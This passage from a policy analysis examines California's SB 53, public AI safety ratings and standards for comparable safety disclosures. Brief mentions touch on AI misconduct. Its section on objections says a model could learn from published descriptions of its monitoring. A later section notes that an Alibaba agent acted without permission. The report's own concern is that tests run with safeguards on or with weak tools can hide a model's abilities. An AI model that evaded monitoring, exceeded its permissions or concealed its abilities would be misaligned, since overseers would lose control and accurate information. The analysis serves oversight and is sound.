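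The ten required subjects make frameworks somewhat easier to compare. For example, a reader can look in each one for the section on internal use, and a large developer that leaves it out is breaking the law. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and tests. One could set its threshold for biological weapons at meaningful help to a novice, and another at help that makes an expert more dangerous. Both would comply, but "below the threshold" would mean something different for each.

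A company can publish its SB 53 framework separately from its voluntary policy. The state can penalise the company for breaking the framework, so the company has a reason to put its firmest promises in the voluntary policy instead. A rater who reads only one of the two could easily misjudge how much the company has promised or how much of that is enforceable.

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and concerned OpenAI rather than a developer that publishes little about risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group replied that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder,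 Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

Attorney General Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Nine months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices. The laws behind these claims are older and broader than SB 53. They let Bonta ask a court to change how OpenAI operates and to take its profits from the alleged conduct, whereas SB 53 allows only a fine.

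The Midas Project couldn't have made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, because DeepSeek has published no commitments it could break. For the first few years, disclosure laws may therefore lead to more accusations against companies that publish commitments than against those that don't.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that SB 53 should be judged partly by the evidence it produces for later policy. It identifies unsettled choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its contributors know the subject well, but several have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

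### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Developers say that disclosure could reveal their trade secrets to competitors. xAI made this argument in December 2025 when it sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". This concern is reasonable, because a rival that learned which sources xAI found useful could use them too without running the same experiments.

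But a summary need not reveal the valuable details. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures instead of suing. The American Bazaar reports that a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The trade-secret argument is even weaker against SB 53, which explicitly allows companies to redact trade secrets and mostly concerns safety procedures, which are of little use to a rival.

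Disclosure could also help attackers. A system card that listed the jailbreaks that worked, or explained how a company monitors its agents, would be useful to someone trying to evade the safeguards. A model trained on published descriptions of its monitoring might learn from them too. SB 53 deals with this by allowing redactions and keeping incident reports confidential. Those exceptions seem justified for technical details, but they are too broad. California will also withhold the number of incidents a named company reported in a given year, although an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

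A more practical complaint is the burden of compliance. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that TechNet, a trade group, lobbied against the bill alongside OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. They argued for a single set of federal rules instead. If fifty states each required a different framework and incident form, safety staff could spend their time on paperwork instead of safety work. Three sets of rules already differ on deadlines, registration and audits.

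The burden of complying with all three laws looks modest for now. They share their main definitions and the ten subjects, so a company can use one framework in all three states, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI itself later endorsed the Illinois law. The burden could become serious if other states chose different definitions, but that is a reason to copy SB 53 closely or to pass a federal law of similar strength.

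The objection that compulsory documents will turn into boilerplate is harder to answer. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for having an undemanding one. A company that promises a specific biological weapons test before each of ten releases and misses two could owe $2 million, while a company that promises tests "where appropriate" and runs none may owe nothing. The first company may therefore make the next version of its framework vaguer to reduce its liability.

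Under SB 53, a company that weakens its framework must publish a justification, which critics can quote, and it may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. A test written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. But lawmakers could require every company to state whether it ran a test in each risk area without prescribing the test, and SB 53 does not require this.

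Finally, companies may argue that the state is forcing them to speak. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, and American courts most readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with another of Musk's companies against a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer that considers talk of catastrophe exaggerated could make the same argument against having to publish a catastrophic-risk assessment.

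Much of SB 53 should survive such a challenge. Whether outsiders tested a model and what they found are matters of fact. A company writes its framework in its own words and can even say that it thinks the risks are small. The assessments are more vulnerable because the state defines the category and the company must make a judgement about it. The AB 2013 ruling offers limited reassurance because it was preliminary and concerned datasets. Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI law, so it evidently intends to keep litigating.

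### California's proposed changes

In November 2026 a state agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended replacing much of this trust in companies with binding rules. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), says the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It also proposes powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

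Baseline standards would address the boilerplate objection, because a company could no longer protect itself by promising little. They might also ease a complaint about audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes TechNet's concern that Illinois would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations". Auditors would have to make fewer such determinations if they had a state standard to apply.

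Other proposals would fill gaps in the incident record. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin adds that they would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in without any argument over definitions. Officials would receive the evaluators' findings unredacted, but the public might not see any more than it does now.

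None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on incident reporting and shutdown powers. A law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless legislators used an urgency measure or a special session.

Stricter duties would have little effect on DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral if those companies remained below the thresholds. SB 53 states that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change its definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them. Outsiders currently can't do this for a developer that keeps its computing power secret.

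## Whether ratings have changed what companies publish

Raters hope that public grades will lead companies to publish more, until publishing becomes normal. There is good evidence that a rating can get companies to disclose things they had kept private, at least when the rater asks them directly, but much less evidence that they keep disclosing.

### Three years of the transparency index

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by some of the index's researchers, presents the fall as a general loss of openness, though it mentions that the criteria changed.

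At least part of the rise in scores came from new disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition. In 2023 the researchers searched the public record themselves, whereas in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, so some of the extra points could have come from information the researchers had previously missed. But Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and that every company scored in both years published something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Others only clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data, which was easy to disclose.

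The fall is much harder to interpret because so much changed at once. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Five companies that had averaged above 60 left the index, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The researchers also had to write the reports for six of the thirteen companies. Those six averaged 25, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own.

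Comparing the same companies removes some of these differences.

| Comparison | Companies | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024, everyone scored | 10, then 14 | +21 |
| 2024 to 2025, everyone scored | 14, then 13 | −17 |
| 2024 to 2025, scored in both years | 9 | −5 to −6 |
| 2024 to 2025, wrote their own report in both years | 7 | −1 to −2 |
| 2023 to 2025, scored in all three editions | 6 | +7 |

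Counting only the nine companies in both editions removes about two-thirds of the 17-point fall. Most of the remaining fall comes from Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The other seven scored almost as well as before, on indicators that were often harder to satisfy. Leaving out Anthropic and Mistral is a little too generous to the industry, though, because a company that stops reporting may really be disclosing less.

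The seven companies' average score barely changed, but some individual scores rose or fell sharply. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. The index does not seem to have established a norm, since a norm would be moving companies closer to a common practice. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much each company prioritizes it.

Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 neither company answered the question it had answered the year before. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Each edition covers a company's current flagship model, so the company decides again each time whether to disclose.

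Even these comparisons require some judgement. Wan and colleagues count Meta's chip disclosure for Llama 4 as a partial regression because it gave only the type of chip, whereas Meta had given the number of chips used for an earlier model. But Meta also disclosed 7.38 million hours of chip use for Llama 4, which is more helpful for estimating computing power than the number of chips alone.

Of the six companies scored in all three editions, the two that began lowest, AI21 Labs and Amazon, improved most, by 41 and 27 points. Meta and OpenAI, first and second of the six in 2023, were last and second-to-last by 2025. This could mean that ratings embarrass companies near the bottom but give those at the top little reason to stay there. Wan and colleagues suggest something similar about the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which all scored near the middle in 2025. But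 six companies are too few to establish a pattern, and xAI and Midjourney apparently tolerate scores of 14.

The index seems to have led to some disclosure relevant to severe risk. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect.

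### Which companies still answer

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the transparency researchers contacted (74%) submitted reports. In 2025, only 7 of 23 (30%) did. The longer list explains little of the drop, since seven reports from 19 companies would still have been only 37%. All seven had taken part before, so no new companies joined after a year of publicity.

A company that stops writing reports may still cooperate with the researchers. Anthropic didn't write one in 2025, but it discussed its draft scores with them at length. Companies have also become more explicit about what they withhold. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30 indicators and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk of revealing trade secrets. In earlier editions, companies had left some of these answers blank. A stated refusal is a small improvement because outsiders then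 know that the company considered the question.

Participation in the AI Safety Index has held up better. Fortune (2025) reports that five of eight companies answered the survey for the Winter 2025 edition. Cumming (2025), announcing the results for the Future of Life Institute, writes that five companies took part "for the first time". This presumably means that the total reached five for the first time, because xAI had answered every earlier edition.

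The number of companies answering stayed at five in 2026, but Meta joined and xAI dropped out. AllMind's *It's 'kind of jarring'* says that Meta did not answer in Winter 2025. The share of companies answering fell from 63% to 56% because the Institute added Mistral, which didn't respond.

Meta is the best example of a company that may have responded to a poor grade. It came sixth of eight in Winter 2025, answered the next survey, and rose to fourth of nine. However, the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. California's disclosure law had also taken effect in January 2026, and Meta revised its safety framework in April, the month the survey arrived. If Meta had just written down its procedures for other reasons, answering the survey would have taken fairly little work.

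xAI stopped answering even though it had done comparatively well, coming fourth in Winter 2025. Its merger with SpaceX may be part of the explanation, since a merger can change who handles such requests and how cautious the lawyers are. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East already calls the company SpaceXAI. Whatever the reason, three editions of cooperation had not made answering a settled habit.

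### xAI and Mistral after their first grades

The low grades that SaferAI gave xAI and Mistral in October 2024 are a rough test of whether a bad grade leads a company to publish. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments five months earlier, promising to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

xAI published a draft framework that February, within the six months that SaferAI's founder had hoped for. The rating may have helped, but the date matches the Seoul deadline. Seven other signatories that SaferAI had not graded in 2024 also published frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, still had no framework in June 2026 despite repeated poor grades from the Future of Life Institute. The pledge therefore predicts publication better than the ratings do, although companies that intended to publish were also more likely to sign.

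Law may explain the timing of xAI's final framework better than ratings do. The framework appeared in August 2025, the month the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. California's bill was also before the legislature. SaferAI gave xAI 18% in July 2025, when only the draft existed. Stelling and colleagues later gave 16% to the final version, which lacked the draft's capability thresholds. A two-point difference means little, but there is no sign that the earlier ratings led xAI to write a stronger document.

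Mistral received a similar grade, had made the same pledge and was subject to the same European law, but it published no framework. Its transparency score also fell, from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025. Some of the fall reflects the researchers having to write Mistral's report and rating a closed model, Medium 3, instead of the open-weight Mistral 7B. But Mistral also went from 15 points to none for information about how it built its model.

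The two companies may have differed because Mistral could comply with the European code in private and had little reason to expect California's law to cover it, while xAI was likely to be covered. Their managers may also simply have made different choices, and two companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

Upcoming laws could also explain the more recent changes. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies' public promises have also put some pressure on them. According to Stanford HAI, British lawmakers cited Google's own commitments when they questioned its delay in releasing a model card for Gemini 2.5. It is easier to criticise a company for breaking a promise than for getting a low score, because the company has already accepted the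 standard it promised to meet.

### How ratings could influence companies indirectly

A rating might change what companies publish even if no company responds to its own grade, for example by showing that a practice is feasible. A company could score 54% by matching the best framework on each of SaferAI's criteria, a figure Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling". Each commitment this would require has already been made by at least one competitor.

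Governance has the largest gap between the ceiling (75%) and the median framework (20%). Only Anthropic describes a dedicated risk executive in detail, and most of the twelve companies score zero on that criterion. Anthropic's example would make it hard for a competitor to argue that such a post is impossible. For analysing and evaluating risk, the ceiling is only 39%, so companies have fewer good examples to copy.

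The ceiling shows what companies have been willing to write, which may be more than they can carry out together. It is also probably a little too high, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select the researchers' most generous scores.

SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its criteria for safety frameworks and the evidence it had collected, while the Institute's own reviewers set the grades. Sharing criteria means companies don't have to satisfy two unrelated standards. But a practice SaferAI overlooked could go unnoticed in both ratings, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. The reviewers do reach some different conclusions, for example on Google DeepMind and Meta.

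Raters influence a company most directly when they help write its framework, as SaferAI did for G42. G42's framework scored 38% on governance, behind only Anthropic's. SaferAI's advice may well have improved the framework, but G42 had already promised at Seoul to publish one.

Templates can also affect what companies publish. In 2025 the transparency researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the examples' format. Wan and colleagues found that answers from different companies had become more standardised. Standardised answers help outsiders compare companies, even when the total amount of information doesn't rise.

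Lawmakers may be the most important audience. Wan and colleagues write that the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress incorporated the 2023 index. This is their own account of their influence, but it is plausible. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the EU's code of practice. European law has also influenced the index. The researchers aligned their 2025 indicators on training data with the summary that the law requires companies to publish, and they expect scores to rise in 2026 for this reason. If scores do rise, the law will be the main immediate cause.

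There is less evidence that investors or buyers use the ratings. Stelling and colleagues argue that investors could use them to judge a company's exposure to AI risks, without showing that any have. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told its business readers that the grades raised questions about the governance of AI vendors, but this warning is not evidence that any buyer cancelled a contract.

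Business customers may still encourage disclosure without consulting a rating. The four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. IBM advertises its models partly on these grounds. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39. Buyers also have little reason to ask about severe risks.

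### Raters' interests

SaferAI's work with G42 creates a conflict of interest, because a rater that advises a company has a stake in the advice looking good. The conflict has little effect on the overall results, since the median score would still be 18% without G42. It could matter more if other companies came to believe that working with the rater was the surest way to get a good score.

The transparency index also has conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM. IBM scored highest, but Google scored only 41, and the answers that earned IBM its points are public.

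The Future of Life Institute's interests are more political. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune that a lack of regulation was to blame for the companies' poor results, and low grades support the Institute's case for new laws. One of its seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the index's indicators covers companies' lobbying on such regulation. The Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell who graded the domain containing that indicator, or how.

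Nonprofit raters also depend on donors, and people who pay for ratings of catastrophic risk presumably take that risk seriously. This probably affects what raters measure more than which company they rank first. Publishing the evidence, as SaferAI and the Institute do, is a good defence against biased grading. It is a weaker defence against a biased choice of criteria, because readers can check that a company was marked fairly on a criterion and still disagree that the criterion matters.

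### Paperwork and candour

Critics of ratings can argue that companies will learn to produce better documents instead of managing risk better. Stelling and colleagues accept that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. Recent revisions partly support this worry, since frameworks became fuller even as four companies weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the weaker promises, but those companies still took the top four places.

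The raters reply that written commitments are worth having because outsiders can hold companies to them. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. This is a good answer for promises but a weaker one for test results, because a company that publishes an alarming result could face a lawsuit even if it has broken no promise.

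After three annual ratings, companies still publish far less about their models' risks than about their abilities. In the 2025 transparency index, 12 of 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

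A rater could lead companies to publish even less by criticising them for what they reveal. After OpenAI disclosed that its outside tests had finished only after broad internal use, the Future of Life Institute advised it to assess the risks before such use. Companies that had disclosed nothing about the timing of their tests received no such advice, though some of them may have done the same thing or worse.

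Despite the criticism, OpenAI shared the top grade for risk assessment, and the Institute credits it with leading that domain. Reviewers also gave Alibaba credit for disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave and for properly handling an incident in which one of its AI agents had acted without permission. The transparency index avoids the problem almost entirely, because a company earns the same point for publishing a bad result as a good one.

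Raters seem to reward candour more often than they punish it, but the larger penalties for candour come from outside the ratings. California's lawsuit against OpenAI drew partly on incidents the company had reported voluntarily, and a few extra points in an index do little to offset that.

Stanford HAI says the whole industry discloses little about training data, computing power, how models are used and how they affect society. Disclosure on many of these subjects has stayed low through three editions of the transparency index. Its researchers don't expect ratings alone to solve the problem, and they now recommend that governments intervene.

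## What disclosures must contain to be comparable

If governments intervene, they will have to specify what companies must publish. Readers cannot compare two companies' system cards, however long, if the companies ran different tests or ran the same test under different conditions. Raters in other fields have struggled with similar problems for years, and their experience helps show which rules matter.

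### Lessons from investing, climate reporting and restaurants

Many investors rely on ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, which cover subjects such as pollution, labour practices and lobbying. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six prominent raters gave to the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about how companies compare and 0 would mean unrelated scores. Credit ratings from different agencies, which estimate whether a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99.

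The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of it. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour court cases. Another 38% came from scope, as when one rater covers lobbying and another leaves it out. Differences in the weights raters gave to each category accounted for only 6%.

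If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, agreeing on weights would do little to reduce disagreement between raters. Weights can determine the order of companies with close scores, such as Meta and Google DeepMind, which were one point apart in SaferAI's study, with Meta ahead. But larger disagreements probably come from what raters read and how they measure it. AI raters may also have particular trouble agreeing because so much of their evidence concerns governance. ESG raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the environment.

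Credit raters have advantages that AI raters lack, because default is a fairly clear event and accounting standards have had a century to converge. Berg and colleagues suggest that regulators could help ESG raters by harmonising what companies disclose and establishing a common list of categories. However, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. It seems right to do the same for AI, with regulators standardising the facts that companies report and raters remaining free to disagree about how to assess them.

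CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, has dealt with non-respondents on a far larger scale than any AI rater. Carrier Management (2022) reported that in 2022 CDP gave an F to more than 29,500 companies that had ignored its request for information or supplied too little. Just over 330 companies got an A. CDP said an F meant it lacked the information to evaluate a company and was "not a reflection of a company's environmental stewardship". But anyone who saw one company's F beside another's A could easily have read the F as a judgment of the company's environmental record.

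CDP has since replaced the F with "Did not disclose", according to its *FAQs*. It still prints the disclaimer, though the new label makes it much less necessary. A rater of AI developers could easily make the same change. If SaferAI had written "Did not disclose" instead of 0 out of 5 beside xAI's name in 2024, few readers would have mistaken it for a finding about xAI's practices.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades show that a simple, compulsory format can influence both businesses and their customers. The county already inspected restaurants for hygiene, but in 1998 it began issuing a standard card showing the grade, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not previously responded to scores, but now an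 A brought in about 5% more than a B. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

The higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. Jin and Leslie's main answer was that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018) refuted this finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and illness then fell just as sharply in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

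Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so the cards probably influenced customers and inspection results. It is much less clear that they prevented illness. Similarly, an improvement in AI developers' forms a year after a new disclosure rule would not show that their models had become safer.

The evidence on whether restaurants must be required to display hygiene grades is mixed. Some cities in Los Angeles County took months to require it, and Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores rose almost as much where restaurants could choose. But the owners may have expected the requirement to reach them soon. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and restaurants there agreed to post only 58% of them online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that the best A-grade restaurants were less likely to post than weaker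 A-grade ones, perhaps because not posting was a way to show confidence. If an AI disclosure form were voluntary, readers would have the same trouble telling whether a company that didn't fill it in was hiding poor practices or was confident in its record.

The restaurants' grades also came from county inspectors, and the card only displayed the result. AI developers run most of their own tests, so a standard form for them has to include much more than a grade.

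### A named model, by launch day

A test result is of little use to a customer who can't tell which model it describes, as with CAICT's anonymised results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It requires developers to state the exact version of the model they tested. This matters because developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, and a result for an early version may understate what the final one can do.

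Companies should publish the result by launch, when customers decide whether to use the model and attackers first get access to it. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese companies had done so for only nine of 857 models. Late publication does the most harm with open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. California already requires its largest developers to publish by launch, so the timing is evidently practical.

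### The same questions, with "no" as an acceptable answer

If companies choose their own topics, each can write at length about what it does well. One system card might describe tests for biological weapons and another might describe rewards for people who find flaws, and readers would learn little about how the two companies compare on either. A fixed list of questions, such as CDP's questionnaire or the Future of Life Institute's survey, prevents this.

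Disclosure questions have to be specific. McCaslin and colleagues preferred to ask whether a report describes the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They avoided prompts such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?", which a company could satisfy with a sentence of filler. They also tried writing the answers themselves and found that many took only a few sentences, so the burden on a company that has done the work should be small.

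Companies should also answer every question with yes, no, not applicable or withheld, and give a reason for any answer except yes. This approach, known as "comply or explain", distinguishes companies that haven't done something from companies that haven't mentioned it.

One of STREAM's criteria already gives companies credit for disclosing what they did not do. Testers often learn a lot by changing the conditions of a test, for example by giving the model extra tools. A report gets partial credit if it either gives the results of such variations or states that the company tried none. It gets full credit if it explains why the company tried none. Admitting this therefore need not lower the company's reporting score, though readers may still think less of its testing.

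### Thresholds that mean the same thing

Companies often define their thresholds in words that nobody can measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If every developer did this, standards could slip across the industry without anyone appearing to fall behind.

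A usable threshold definition has to specify who the model would be helping, what they are trying to do and what resources they have. One of McCaslin and colleagues' examples describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most dangerous regulated pathogens. Two companies that used this definition would be judging their models against the same threshold, even if they disagreed about whether a model had reached it.

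Companies also need to link the threshold to test scores. STREAM gives full credit to a report that states which scores would be evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether the company decided this before it ran the test. In the paper's example, people with an undergraduate science education average 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test. A model that scores below that very probably can't give expert laboratory help. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding somebody through an experiment. The company would therefore have to do more testing if the model scored higher.

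Common definitions will be harder to write for cyberattacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members on the main thresholds. It also warns that clear thresholds are inherently difficult to set, because new software flaws keep appearing while companies fix old ones. A threshold tied to today's list of flaws could be out of date within months. Regulators would have to date and revise each definition, and companies would have to report which version they had used. Agreement among the Forum's members also wouldn't bind developers outside it.

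### Enough detail to interpret a score

OpenAI's system card for its o3 model shows that comparisons between models can depend heavily on a detail most readers would skip. The company used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

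OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement. OpenAI's card mentioned the format but didn't explain how it might affect the results. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so OpenAI was hardly being deceptive.

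STREAM has 28 criteria, in six groups, that are meant to prevent such misunderstandings:

- **The threat.** What danger does the test concern, and what does a typical question look like?
- **The test.** How many questions are there, in what format, and who or what graded the answers?
- **Drawing out abilities.** Which safeguards were on, and what did testers do to get the model's best performance?
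- **Results.** What were the average and best scores, over how many runs, and how uncertain are they?
- **Comparison.** How did human experts do, and how did the company recruit them?
- **Interpretation.** What did the company conclude, how long did it have to study the results before release, and did anyone disagree?

The questions about safeguards are especially important because a company that tests a model only with its safeguards on, and doesn't disclose this, can make a dangerous model appear to lack hazardous knowledge.

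A score also needs something to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly about level with them on the other three. They point out that this comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did.

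Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 against 23 criteria. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

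Reporting varied a lot even within one document. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's it was 5 of 19. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they were applying it to reports that predated it, but they sent each company their judgements before finishing. The results show that readers couldn't properly compare even the companies that published most, though they don't show that these companies tested badly.

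A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a poor test or a dangerous model, because STREAM grades only the reporting. Its first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out red teaming and uplift studies, in which researchers measure whether people do a task better with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

Disclosures about tests of agents need further details. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation, lists the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) and the set-up of the sandbox in which it runs. A company could report a low score for a strong model by giving it poor tools, and a reader who didn't know about the tools couldn't tell.

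### Changes and redactions that readers can see

Companies revise their frameworks often, sometimes as a sensible response to new evidence and sometimes to quietly drop an inconvenient promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell which it is without a log of changes and the reasons for them. California's rule on material changes helps only partly, because the company decides what counts as material. People who write such logs also overlook changes, so companies should keep every old version online. Anyone could then compare two versions in seconds with ordinary software.

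Test reports also need change logs. If a developer switched from the harder virology format to the easier one, its next model could score much higher without knowing any more virology. A switch in the other direction could make a more dangerous model appear safer. Logging the change of format would prevent both mistakes.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, particularly about biological weapons. But readers can't tell an unmarked omission from work the company never did. McCaslin and colleagues give an example test question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the method blacked out. Readers can still see how hard the question is, and a note gives the approximate length of each long passage removed from the answer.

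When a redaction removes something that readers need, STREAM lets the company show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. A statement such as "The score was below the limit the company set in advance" would answer the main question, but "We have seen the results" would reveal almost nothing. California's rules on redactions don't require anyone outside the company to vouch for what is missing.

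### Models that only staff use

If companies report only at launch, they never have to report on models they don't launch. This would be a serious gap, because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A developer could also use a powerful model internally for months before publishing anything about it.

Companies could publish much of what California collects confidentially on this subject without helping competitors. A company could state whether its staff use a model substantially more capable than its public ones, when they began, and whether it had finished testing the model for dangerous abilities by then. OpenAI has disclosed when its outside tests finished, so at least one leading developer considers this kind of fact safe to publish.

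### Someone to check the answers

A standard form makes companies' claims easier to compare, but the claims can still be false. Volkswagen had to report its diesel cars' emissions in a standard way, but it manipulated the tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite this as one of several cases in which companies used flawed or selective evidence to support safety claims.

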